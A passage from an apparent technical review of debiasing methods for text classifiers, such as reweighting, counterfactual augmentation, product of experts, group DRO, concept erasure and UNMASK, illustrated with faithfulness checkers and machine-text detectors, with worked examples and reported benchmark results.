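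HalluPeer also lacks a baseline trained on the reviews without the papers. Lin and colleagues cut training inputs at 4,096 tokens, which is shorter than most conference papers, so the detector may often have had to classify a statement without the passage that would confirm or refute it. In those cases, it could only have learned from the review.

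## Debiasing by changing the training data

HalluPeer's developers avoided some biases by pairing each altered sentence with its original. A developer who already has a biased dataset can try to achieve something similar by changing the data before fine-tuning and leaving the training procedure alone. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, point out that methods of this kind usually assume that the developer knows the spurious correlation beforehand, which is hard to find out for real datasets. How much the developer has to know depends on the method:

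| Change to the data | What the developer must know or have |
|---|---|
| Balance sources and labels | The source of every text |
| Add edited copies of texts | Which content determines the label, or which features do not |
| Filter out easy examples | A weak model that picks up the bias and little else |
| Generate new examples | A list of features to keep unrelated to the label |
| Add sources | Sources whose biases differ |
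| Add target data | Labelled texts from the place of use |

### Balancing sources and labels

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts from each of two sources. In source A, 80% of the texts are positive, and in source B, 20% are.

| Source and label | Texts | Texts after downsampling | Weight per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 800 | 200 | 0.625 |
| A, negative | 200 | 200 | 2.5 |
| B, positive | 200 | 200 | 2.5 |
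| B, negative | 800 | 200 | 0.625 |

Downsampling, as *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) sets it out, cuts every group at random to the size of the smallest one. Here that leaves 800 of the 2,000 texts. Reweighting keeps all the texts and multiplies the loss on each by

weight = N / (K · n)

where N is the number of texts, K the number of groups and n the size of the text's own group. The common groups get 2,000 / (4 × 800) = 0.625 and the rare ones 2,000 / (4 × 200) = 2.5, so each group contributes equally to the loss. Upsampling has much the same effect by repeating the rare texts.

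After any of these changes, half of the texts from each source are positive, so traces of the source do not help a classifier predict the label during standard training.

Downsampling discards 60% of the data in this example. Reweighting makes the result depend heavily on 400 texts and reduces the effective sample size to 1,280, by a standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw². A developer who can accept unequal classes may lose less by downsampling until both sources are 80% positive. This keeps 1,250 texts, all of A and 250 from B, but only 50 of them are negatives from B.

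Reweighting is also harder to get right. In a toy example in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), the model learned the correct feature with both methods, but the reweighted model's worst-group accuracy fell again as training went on, so the researchers had to stop training early. This is probably because a flexible network eventually memorises the rare texts, and their loss is then close to zero whatever their weight. Choosing when to stop requires validation texts with known sources.

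The evidence for text classifiers is encouraging. Tan and colleagues used nearly the same 80/20 split as this example and found that downsampling raised average worst-group accuracy from 0.57 to 0.65 on data with the opposite correlation.

Balancing fails when a group is empty. If all the positives come from A and all the negatives from B, the smallest group has no texts, so downsampling to its size would delete the whole dataset. Reweighting fails too, because the formula for the weights divides by zero and no weight can supply the missing texts. If the whole dataset comes from one source, there are only two groups, and balancing them only changes the class proportions. Machine-text detection always has empty groups if the source is the author or generator, since no person writes a generator's texts. A developer can still balance other attributes, such as topic, journal or year.

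Nearly empty groups also cause problems. If a group in the example dataset had only five texts, each would get a weight of about 100. Tan and colleagues warn that balancing is impractical when there are many rare sources, because the rarest one limits how much data remains. They also warn that a continuous attribute, such as a pollution level, has no natural groups.

Many datasets do not record the sources of their texts. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) notes that balancing only the classes does not require this information and can work surprisingly well. Class balancing would do nothing here, because each class already has 1,000 texts.

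Balancing also affects how often the classifier predicts each label on new data. *SHAM-Bench* shows that a checker fine-tuned on RAGTruth's summaries, most of which contain little unsupported text, predicted similarly low rates on other datasets and missed errors where they were more common. A checker trained on a half-and-half mixture may instead flag too many errors when nearly all the summaries are faithful, and would then need a new threshold.

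### Counterfactual augmentation

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies of existing texts. The editor can change the content that determines the label, and the label with it, and leave everything else alone. The reverse is to change only features that should not matter and keep the label. The earlier example of the council and the library allows both:

| Edit | Article | Summary | Label |
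|---|---|---|---|
| None | The council voted on Tuesday to postpone its plan to close the Elm Street library. | The council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library. | Unfaithful |
| Change the evidence | The council voted on Tuesday to carry out its plan to close the Elm Street library. | Unchanged | Faithful |
| Change the style | Unchanged | On Tuesday, councillors voted to shut the library on Elm Street. | Unfaithful |

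The first two rows have the same summary and opposite labels, and both versions of the article contain every word of that summary. A classifier that reads only the summary, or only counts the words it shares with the article, can do no better than chance on this pair. The third row breaks any link between one outlet's phrasing and the label.

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) applied similar edits to evidence for fact checking. The researchers kept each claim and either removed information from the evidence, which made it insufficient, or added a distracting sentence at the end, which did not change the label. They used agreement between models instead of human labels for the shortened evidence.

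In machine-text detection, the label records who wrote the text, so editing an abstract can't change its label. Format counterfactuals are edits that keep the label, but Voznyuk and Grabovoy note that nothing similar is possible for word length.

The best-known trial is by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes, and the study, which also covered inference data, cost $10,778. They then compared classifiers trained on equal amounts of data. The results for BERT were:

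| Accuracy, % | 3,400 original reviews | 1,700 original and 1,700 edited |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

With the edited data, BERT lost 1.7 points on familiar data and gained about four or five on the three new datasets. Across five types of model, the edited data improved results on the new datasets in 14 of 15 comparisons. The editing left traces, since BERT could distinguish edited reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy. These traces did no harm because the edited and original reviews had the same balance of labels. If a developer edited only the unfaithful summaries, the traces would become a new shortcut for the classifier.

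For natural language inference, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. Kaushik and colleagues report that the accuracy of a classifier given only the hypothesis fell from 69% to 44%. Part of that drop is due to using less training data, 8,300 pairs instead of 500,000. With 8,300 unedited pairs, accuracy was 60.2%, so the edits account for about 16 points of the drop. Always choosing the most common label would give 34.7% accuracy.

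However, a less biased dataset did not produce a better classifier. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 augmented pairs and on 8,300 ordinary ones. Training on the augmented pairs gave no advantage on MNLI, which covers other genres. It did give better results than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone, so the edited examples were useful as extra data, but no more useful than ordinary examples. Edited copies repeat most of the original's wording, and the augmented set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

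*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for why counterfactual augmentation can fail. If a text has two genuine cues and editors change only one, the other stays the same while the label flips, so in the edited data it looks as irrelevant as a spurious cue. In the paper's linear model, where the genuine cues together are as strong as the spurious ones, augmentation does more harm than good if the edited cues carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

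RoBERTa showed the same effect. Training it on edits that only inserted words, rather than on ordinary data, raised its accuracy on new edits of that kind from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered its accuracy on edits involving negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Using more kinds of edit, with the number of examples fixed, improved results on MNLI. When trained on the full augmented set, BERT did about as well as with ordinary data (60.2% and 59.7%), while RoBERTa did worse (70.0% and 73.8%), perhaps because a stronger pretrained model already learns varied cues from ordinary examples.

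Training data for faithfulness checking would probably benefit from varied edits to names, numbers, dates, causes and degrees of certainty. FactCC makes its edits with a few rules, which cover only some of these changes. Looser rewrites may also help. In sentiment classification, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that looser rewrites by a language model improved results more than minimal edits did.

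### Filtering out easy examples

Filtering does not require the developer to name the bias. A typical procedure is:

1. Train a weak model, such as a linear classifier, on part of the data.
2. Use it to classify the rest, and repeat with other random divisions.
3. Remove the examples that it classifies correctly most often.
4. Train the real classifier on what remains.

The weak model should be able to learn surface features but not the task. Chew and colleagues cite research showing that no single size of shallow model captures spurious correlations in general, and that choosing a suitable size requires information about the bias. The developer therefore still needs some knowledge of the bias, which filtering was meant to make unnecessary.

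In the example with two sources, a weak model that recognised only the source would classify 1,600 of the 2,000 texts correctly. Removing all 1,600 would leave 400 texts in which the source always indicates the wrong label, a stronger correlation than the original. Removing 1,200 of them would leave the same balanced 800 texts as downsampling, but a developer without source labels would not know how many to remove. If each class had its own source, the weak model would classify every text correctly, and removing those texts would leave no training data.

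Li and colleagues report that training on filtered data consistently lowers accuracy on familiar data and can lower it on new data too. They consider filtered sets more useful for testing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy tried a softer form, giving easy examples less weight, but it did little better. RoBERTa's average macro-F1 fell from 0.981 to 0.836 on familiar subsets and from 0.662 to 0.657 on unfamiliar ones.

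Filtering also concentrates label noise, because a weak model's prediction usually disagrees with a wrong label, and the filter then keeps that example. Seo and colleagues found that 6.7% of the labels in fact-checking data were wrong. If a filter removed 60% of the examples but none of the mislabelled ones, that share would rise to about 17%.

A more targeted approach removes words instead of texts. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, looked for sentences that place a different word in a similar context, and calculated for each word w

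τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Here, s is one of the N sentences that contain w, s* is its closest match without w, and the labels y are 1 or −1. A match for "it's refreshing to see a movie that" had "rare" in place of "refreshing" and the opposite label, so that pair contributes 2. Replacing "spielberg" with "kevin" left the label positive, so that pair contributes 0. These results suggest that "refreshing" is a genuine cue and the director's name is not.

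Matches are often poor, so they combined this value with measures of match quality and trained a word classifier on 200 to 300 words that people had marked as spurious or genuine. Its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.82 on four datasets of film and book reviews and toxic comments. Removing the words most likely to be spurious could improve accuracy on texts where such words are misleading. The method suits tasks in which single words indicate the label, but in faithfulness checking a word must be compared with the document to tell whether it is evidence of an error.

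### Generating new examples

If too little would survive a filter, a developer can generate new examples and filter those. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) does this in two stages. It first discards generated pairs whose intended label gets a low probability from a model trained on the original data. Most of the discarded pairs had bad grammar or wrong labels. It then applies a filter based on how strongly each surface feature predicts a label. The usual statistic for this is

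z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂ is the share of them with a given label and p₀ is the share expected by chance. If a word occurs in 400 summaries and 60% of those are faithful, then z is 4 on balanced data, which is very unlikely to be chance. With 40 summaries and the same percentage, z is only 1.3. The filter rejects new examples that would strengthen the large correlations.

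The two stages can work against each other. The first-stage model learned from biased data, so it may give low confidence to the examples that contradict the bias. In the earlier worked example of a source cue and a content cue, the best classifier gave the correct label a probability of only 0.43 when the content cue was right and the source cue was misleading. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would remove every such text. The second stage covers only the features on its list. If it checks them one at a time, it misses cues that work only in combination, such as the pairs of code words that Feng and colleagues planted.

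For summaries, the generator also has to produce convincing errors. *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (2022) hides key information in both the article and its reference summary, then has a model write a summary from what is left. The model has to guess the missing facts but stays on the article's topic. The researchers contrast this with FactCC and DocNLI, which alter a true summary without consulting the article. If people wrote the faithful summaries, a classifier could still use authorship as a shortcut, unless the same model also rewrites the faithful summaries.

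### Adding sources

Adding texts from a second source reduces bias only if that source's biases differ from the first's. Suppose a formatting cue matches the label in 90% of the texts from the first source. If it also matches in 90% of the second, the pooled figure is still 90%. If it matches in only 10% of an equally large second source, the pooled figure is 50% and the cue is useless by itself. If the cue never occurs in the second source, it is still 90% reliable where it does occur, and a classifier can still use it there. Pooling the three related arXiv subsets, for instance, would add texts without weakening the line-break shortcut.

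Pooling can also create a bias that neither source had. In an equal mixture of Polytope, where few summaries count as consistent, and SummEval, where most do, a checker that could tell only which dataset a summary came from would be right about its consistency 92% of the time. Tan and colleagues list this kind of bias among the reasons why more sources can make a classifier worse. It is best to balance the labels within each source after pooling, which again requires a record of each text's source.

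The clearest evidence that variety in training data can matter more than quantity comes from models that write summaries, not from classifiers. Demeter, Agarwal and colleagues (*Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice*, 2023) fine-tuned the summariser BART on each of six collections (news, scientific papers, biomedical papers, bills, government reports and Reddit posts) and on an even mixture of all six. They scored the output with ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary.

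| Training data for BART | Average ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|
| The collection that matches the test data | 17.3 |
| Mixture, 105,000 documents | 15.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, 300,000 documents | 7.5 |

The mixture did twice as well as a news collection almost three times its size. Three of the researchers also rated summaries of 60 documents for useful information, comparing them with human-written summaries without reading the documents. The mixture scored 3.76 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for matching data and 2.27 for CNN/DailyMail.

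The training mixture included all six kinds of test document, so the experiment shows the benefit of covering expected domains but does not test transfer to an unseen one. Training detectors of machine-written text on pooled benchmarks brought little or no gain on a benchmark left out of training.

### Adding labelled examples from the target domain

A developer who knows where the classifier will be used can label some texts from there and train on them. How much this helps depends on the model and the number of texts. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, training on 484 scientific claims only slightly improved a DeBERTa model already trained on HaluEval, but it improved PubMedBERT much more.

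Chundru and Biswas estimate that a usable checker for a new domain needs about 5,000 labelled examples. They base this on training DeBERTa with different amounts of HaluEval data. F1 rose from almost zero with 2,100 examples to 0.70 with 5,300, 0.82 with half the data and 0.95 with all 21,000. But labelling every example as hallucinated would already give an F1 of 0.67, so 10,000 looks like a safer estimate for this model. Models already trained on a related task can need fewer examples. The essay detectors, for instance, gained about 20 points from further training on labelled essays.

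Target data can also contain shortcuts. If the new examples all come from one journal and one generator, the classifier may learn a new bias in place of the old one.

### When another shortcut remains

All of these methods can remove one shortcut and leave others in place. If unfaithful summaries are longer than faithful ones in both A and B, a classifier trained on the balanced set of 800 texts can still use length to predict the label. Normalising the format of the arXiv abstracts removed the line breaks, but the surface probe still scored about 0.74 from features such as word length.

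Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Joshi and He found that workers often edited inference examples in predictable ways, which made negation words a stronger sign of contradiction. On test examples where a negation word pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 57.5% with ordinary data to 49.6% with augmented data. High word overlap was also a stronger sign of entailment in the edited data. Early faithfulness checkers relied on this shortcut, so editing summary data in the same way could reinforce it.

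Discarding data carries a similar risk. In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, a learner adopts a complex content rule only when it has enough examples to justify the rule's length. If that takes 20,000 texts, cutting a dataset from 40,000 to 16,000 could remove the source cue but leave the learner relying on another simple cue instead of the content.

*CoBA* (2025) tries to address several biases at once. A language model breaks a text into short statements of who did what, changes some of them, and writes a new text from the result. This changes the wording more thoroughly than a minimal edit, but it adds the model's style to the training data. In machine-text detection, the human class would then contain the signal the detector is supposed to find.

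## Debiasing by changing the training objective or the trained model

A developer can also leave a biased dataset as it is and change the loss that the classifier minimises, or alter the classifier after training. Researchers often test such methods on natural language inference, by training a classifier on MNLI and running it on HANS. The sentences in each HANS pair share most of their words, whether or not the first entails the second. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". A classifier that treats word overlap as a sign of entailment gets such pairs wrong.

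### Product of experts

In this method, a second model learns the bias so that the main classifier has less reason to. He (2022), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, describes three steps:

1. Train a bias model that sees only the suspected shortcut, such as the hypothesis without the premise.
2. Train the main classifier on the full text, but compute the loss from the product of the two models' probabilities. The bias model stays fixed.
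3. Discard the bias model and use the main classifier alone on new data.

The combined probability of a label y is

p(y | x) = p_bias(y | x) · p_main(y | x) / Σ_y′ p_bias(y′ | x) · p_main(y′ | x)

and the loss is −ln p for the correct label. Suppose there are two labels and the main classifier is undecided, giving each a probability of 0.5.

| Bias model's probability for the correct label | Loss | Push on the main classifier |
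|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as standard training) | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

The last column shows the size of the loss gradient with respect to the main classifier's log-odds. The gradient is nine times as large for a text that contradicts the bias as for one that the bias model classifies correctly.

The log-odds of the two models are added together. In the earlier worked example, the source cue contributed log-odds of 1.39 and the content cue 1.10. A bias model that sees only the source contributes the 1.39, so the loss is lowest when the main classifier contributes 1.10 for the content and nothing for the source. The main classifier's accuracy is then 75% both before and after the correlation reverses.

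That result requires a bias model that learns only the bias. If it also learns some of the content, the main classifier gets less training signal from that content. The method also fails when each label's texts come from a different source, because the bias model then classifies nearly every text correctly and leaves the main classifier almost no loss to learn from. Voznyuk and Grabovoy had this problem when they gave less weight to arXiv abstracts that their surface probe classified easily.

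He reports results for BERT from 2019 with three different bias models:

| What the bias model sees | MNLI accuracy, % | F1 on HANS pairs without entailment |
|---|---|---|
| No bias model | 84.5 | 36.4 |
| The hypothesis alone | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| Both sentences as unordered words | 82.1 | 48.3 |
| Hand-chosen features of word overlap | 81.7 | 57.7 |

The gain was largest when the researchers gave the bias model the shortcut that HANS tests, but that version also lost the most on MNLI. *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant* (2022) lists results for a related method on FEVER, where a classifier checks a claim against evidence, much as a faithfulness checker does. Accuracy fell from 85.4% to 83.3% on FEVER itself, but rose from 55.2% to 60.4% and from 63.2% to 64.9% on two versions of a test set in which the claim alone does not reveal the label.

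Results on HANS may exaggerate both the problem and the benefit of fixing it. BERT was 86.3 points more accurate on HANS pairs with entailment than on those without, but the gap was only 13.9 points on high-overlap pairs from MNLI. The HANS sentences are artificial, so part of the failure may come from unfamiliar constructions.

Better pretraining and longer fine-tuning also help. RoBERTa-large reached 77.1% on HANS with standard training, compared with 62.5% for BERT, and He reports that longer fine-tuning outperformed a debiasing method. These gains still depended on counterexamples in the training data. MNLI has only 727 pairs with high overlap and no entailment, under 0.2% of the training set, and removing such examples cut accuracy on HANS. Product of experts also needs counterexamples, since it can only give more influence to those already in the training data. It also takes longer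 to train because it needs a separate bias model (*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, 2026).

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, needs a record of the group each training text belongs to, such as its combination of source and label. It then minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

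min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, n_g for the number of texts in group g and ℓ for the loss on one text. In practice, training keeps a weight for each group and raises it whenever that group's loss is high. The worked example shows how this changes which classifier comes out best:

| Classifier | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|
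| Source and content cues | 0.42 | 1.28 |
| Content cue only | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Standard training selects the classifier in the first row, and group DRO selects the one in the second. Group size does not affect the objective, although a very small group gives an unreliable estimate of its loss. An empty group has no loss to minimise, so group DRO cannot help when each class comes from a different source. As with reweighting, a large network can memorise the training texts, so group DRO needs strong regularisation or early stopping.

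Just Train Twice replaces the group labels with the mistakes of a first classifier:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way, usually for a short time.
2. Collect the training texts that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second classifier from scratch, counting each of those texts several times.

In the earlier dataset of 2,000 texts from two sources, a first classifier that follows the source misclassifies 400 texts. If the second classifier counts each of these four times, they balance the other 1,600 and the source no longer predicts the label. If it counts them ten times, the correlation reverses. A few texts with known groups therefore help developers choose the multiplier. Like filtering, the method increases the influence of wrongly labelled texts.

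Both methods raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which toxicity correlates with mentions of religious, ethnic and other groups. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists 57.1% for standard training, 69.3% for Just Train Twice and 69.9% for group DRO.

### Domain-adversarial training

A third approach removes traces of the source from the encoder's output. Abassy, Elozeiri and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-DetectAIve*, used it to detect machine-written text, with three connected parts. RoBERTa turns each text into a vector, one classifier predicts the label from that vector, and another predicts the source. Training improves both classifiers, but a "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the source classifier's gradient before it reaches RoBERTa. RoBERTa's weights therefore change in the direction that makes the source harder to predict.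 The encoder minimises

L_label − λ · L_source

while the source classifier minimises L_source. The setting λ controls how strongly training removes the source.

The developer must know the source of each training text. *EAGLE* (2024) treats each text generator as a source. It trains on labelled text from several generators and uses no text from the one it will have to detect. Earlier applications often added unlabelled text from the target domain.

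Hiding the source can also hide the content when the two are correlated. In the worked example, the content cue agrees with the source in 65% of the training texts, because both tend to agree with the label. Keeping the content cue in the vector would therefore help the source classifier, and a large λ would push the encoder to drop the cue. Balancing the labels within each source first avoids this conflict. If each label has its own source, removing all information about the source also removes all information about the label.

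Abassy and colleagues trained their detector on six sources, including arXiv abstracts and peer reviews, to distinguish four degrees of machine involvement. Adversarial training raised RoBERTa's macro-F1 from 94.65 to 96.06. But the test texts came from the same six sources, so this result does not show whether the detector transfers better to new ones. They also tested a detector on two unfamiliar datasets, where its macro-F1 was 66.6 and 55.0, but did not report the adversarial version's results on those datasets.

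Adversarial training can use other adversaries, such as the paraphrasing model in RADAR. RADAR did not rely on formatting in arXiv abstracts, but Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that it detected only 23% to 33% of the machine-written ones.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation keeps cues whose reliability is the same in every source, or "environment", and penalises the rest. The usual practical version, as Grunenwald and colleagues set it out, minimises

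Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (∂R_e(w·Φ) / ∂w at w = 1)² ]

R_e is the average loss in environment e, Φ(x) is the classifier's log-odds for a text, and w multiplies the log-odds of every text. The derivative shows whether the loss in one environment would fall if the classifier became more or less confident about every text. It is zero when the classifier's overall confidence suits that environment.

Suppose the source cue in the worked example is a formatting habit that agrees with the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in another of equal size. The content cue agrees 75% of the time in both. The derivatives are:

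| Classifier | 70% environment | 90% environment | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting and content cues | 0.087 | −0.087 | 0 |
| Content cue only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two-cue classifier is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so its penalty is positive in both. Its ordinary loss, summed over the environments, is still lower than the content-only classifier's (0.83 against 1.12). Its penalty terms add up to 0.015, so the content-only classifier has the lower total only when λ exceeds about 19.

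A developer with a single-source dataset has only the pooled column. The two errors in confidence cancel, the penalty is zero for both classifiers, and the method reduces to standard training. Splitting the data at random does not help, because the shortcut is then about equally reliable in each part. The environments need to differ in how well the shortcut predicts the label, which fits the theorems of Lin and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues.

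Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier research on text that likewise found little benefit from treating MNLI's genres as environments, but better results when researchers built the environments to differ in a known bias. Their own experiments with such environments also showed large gains. For faithfulness checking, CNN/DailyMail and XSum might make useful environments, since word overlap is a weaker sign of faithfulness in XSum.

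### Retraining the last layer

The encoder may have learned the content cues even if the classifier mostly uses the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting therefore keeps the encoder and replaces only the classification head:

1. Fine-tune a classifier in the standard way and freeze its encoder.
2. Assemble a set of texts with equal numbers from each group.
3. Compute the vector h for each of these texts, and fit new weights W and b in softmax(Wh + b), with a penalty on large weights.

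The method needs group labels only for the balanced set, which can be much smaller than the training set. It also takes little compute, since the last step is a logistic regression. But new weights cannot recover content that the encoder never learned or that a linear layer cannot extract from h.

### Erasing a direction from the encoder's output

Instead of giving an unwanted feature less weight, a developer can delete it from the vector. If P_F projects a vector z onto the directions that carry a feature F, the edited vector is

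ẑ = z − P_F(z)

A refined version called LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the feature from the edited vectors better than one that always gives the same answer. Finding the directions requires examples labelled for the feature.

Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, trained a logistic regression on vectors from a frozen RoBERTa to detect AI-generated text. They used the SemEval detection data, which covers Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit, peer reviews and arXiv abstracts. With unedited vectors, the average accuracy was 73.0%. Erasing information about the overall syntax of sentences raised it to 75.1%. Disabling the attention heads in the first layer raised it to 76.0%, but results for individual pairs of sources ranged from 7.1 points worse to 18.9 points better.

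The 73.0% figure appears to include tests on the training source, where accuracy was almost perfect. The paper's averages for each source imply an accuracy of about 66.4% on other sources alone. Detectors trained on the arXiv abstracts transferred worst, at 55.2%. Kuznetsov and colleagues point to unusual punctuation and sentence lengths, but line breaks also separate the classes in these abstracts, and RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps them. If line breaks are the cause, normalising the text would be a more direct remedy than erasing syntax.

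Erasure works best for features that are irrelevant to the task, such as exclamation marks that researchers added to one class. Other features, such as the word "not" and word overlap, are misleading by themselves but necessary for the right answer. In an inference experiment, repeatedly removing information about overlap could also remove what the classifier needed for the task, whereas removing information about the added punctuation did not.

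Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, makes a similar argument about machine-text detectors. Language models write predictable prose, and fine-tuned detectors partly measure how predictable a text is. This helps them recognise generators they have never seen, but polished human writing is predictable too, so they flag it. Smirnov tried to remove these false alarms with several of the methods above:

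| Method | Detection of unseen generators | False alarms on formal human text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | Fell from 0.76 to 0.16 | Rose from 0.21 to 0.32 |
| LEACE | Unchanged | Rose by 0.107 |
| Invariance penalties, ELECTRA encoder | Stayed high | Fell from 0.046 to 0.040 |
| Invariance penalties, RoBERTa encoder | Fell from 0.87 to 0.10 | Not given |

The rows use different human texts and thresholds, so their figures can't be compared with each other, but none of the methods substantially reduced the false alarms. Smirnov concludes that debiasing cannot work here, because the cue that causes the false alarms is also the one that transfers to new data. The supporting proofs cover only detectors whose bias depends on a single direction in their vectors. Fast-DetectGPT, which corrects for how predictable similar wordings would be, did not rate formal human writing as more machine-like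 than informal writing. The problem therefore seems to lie in how fine-tuned detectors work rather than in detection itself.

### Cutting small components from the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, alter the weights after fine-tuning, without further training. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the difference as a sum of simple matrices in order of size:

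ΔW = W_ft − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

They then keep only the k largest components:

W_new = W_base + Σ_{i ≤ k} σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Their hypothesis is that fine-tuning stores broadly useful patterns in the large components and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, in the small ones.

They tested three generative models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and a paraphrase dataset. They measured the gap in accuracy between texts where the shortcut points to the correct label and texts where it does not. Keeping 5% to 20% of the components narrowed this gap by 23% to 68% in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The abstract describes reductions of up to five times on CivilComments, but 68% corresponds to about three times. Keeping random components or only the smallest ones worked less well.

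The method needs no group labels, but choosing how much to cut requires them. Sun and Troitskii report the best setting for each combination, which they could identify only by measuring the gap on texts with known groups. A developer without such texts might get worse results.

The hypothesis about small components is also uncertain, because cutting the update moves a model back towards its state before fine-tuning, which could narrow the gap by itself. Sun and Troitskii's test with film reviews shows this effect in isolation. They added a marker to every negative review and to no positive ones, so the model learned only the marker during fine-tuning. As they cut more of the update, accuracy on balanced data rose from about 0.51 to 0.87, because the original model could already classify reviews. An encoder such as RoBERTa cannot classify reviews before fine-tuning, since it has no trained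 classification head. If each class in a dataset came from a different source, cutting the update would probably reduce the encoder's accuracy to about chance.

### Hiding keywords during fine-tuning

In 2021, Moon, Mo and colleagues, in *MASKER*, proposed a method for classifiers that rely too much on a few words. It does not need a list of those words in advance:

1. Fine-tune a classifier in the standard way and select the words that receive the most attention across the whole dataset, ten times as many words as there are classes.
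2. Train a new classifier with the ordinary loss and two additional tasks.
3. For one task, hide each keyword with a probability of 0.5 and have the model restore it from the context.
4. For the other, hide each of the remaining words with a probability of 0.9 and train the model to give every label the same probability.

The total loss is

L = L_label + λ₁ · L_restore + λ₂ · L_uniform

The last term penalises confident predictions made from keywords without their context. For BERT trained on food reviews and tested on film reviews, the method reduced the gap between familiar and new data from 19.2 to 10.9 points. The method cannot detect shortcuts that are not words, such as line breaks or length. It could also harm a faithfulness checker if the selected keywords include the names and numbers the checker has to verify.

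*Kill two birds with one stone* (2025) takes a less targeted approach, adding noise while training a machine-text detector so that texts of the same class vary more. The detector averaged 86.1% accuracy on seven unseen domains, at least 5.55 points above the methods it was compared with.

### UNMASK

Most of these methods depend on someone knowing the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this step and also check that a classifier really uses the shortcuts they find:

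1. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Software removes duplicates and repairs faulty code. It then keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and selects the ten best.
3. For each pattern, a screening test looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier does not predict the associated label unusually often on them, the pattern is dropped.
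4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
5. If the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, the pattern counts as a shortcut.
6. Each confirmed pattern divides the training data into groups by label and by whether the pattern is present. Equal samples from these groups serve for debiasing.

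For MNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 reached the statistical tests. Of the final ten, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. These are four of them:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability after editing, points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
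| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the pattern is associated with the label in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a classifier does not necessarily use a pattern that is strongly associated with the label. That is true in general, but the row is weak evidence for it. The average change is almost as large as for negation, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few texts.

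They then tried several debiasing methods with the confirmed patterns. The best on HANS was a product of experts with additional weights to balance the patterns across labels. It raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 points, to 65.0%, and lowered its MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. However, BERT started at only 52.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while other researchers got 61% to 62.5% from BERT with standard training. An older method, Learned-Mixin+H, reached a similar 65.8% with prior knowledge of the bias, so the advance is mainly that nobody had to specify the bias in advance. RoBERTa gained 4.08 points from a baseline of 74.5%, which was already well above the debiased BERT.

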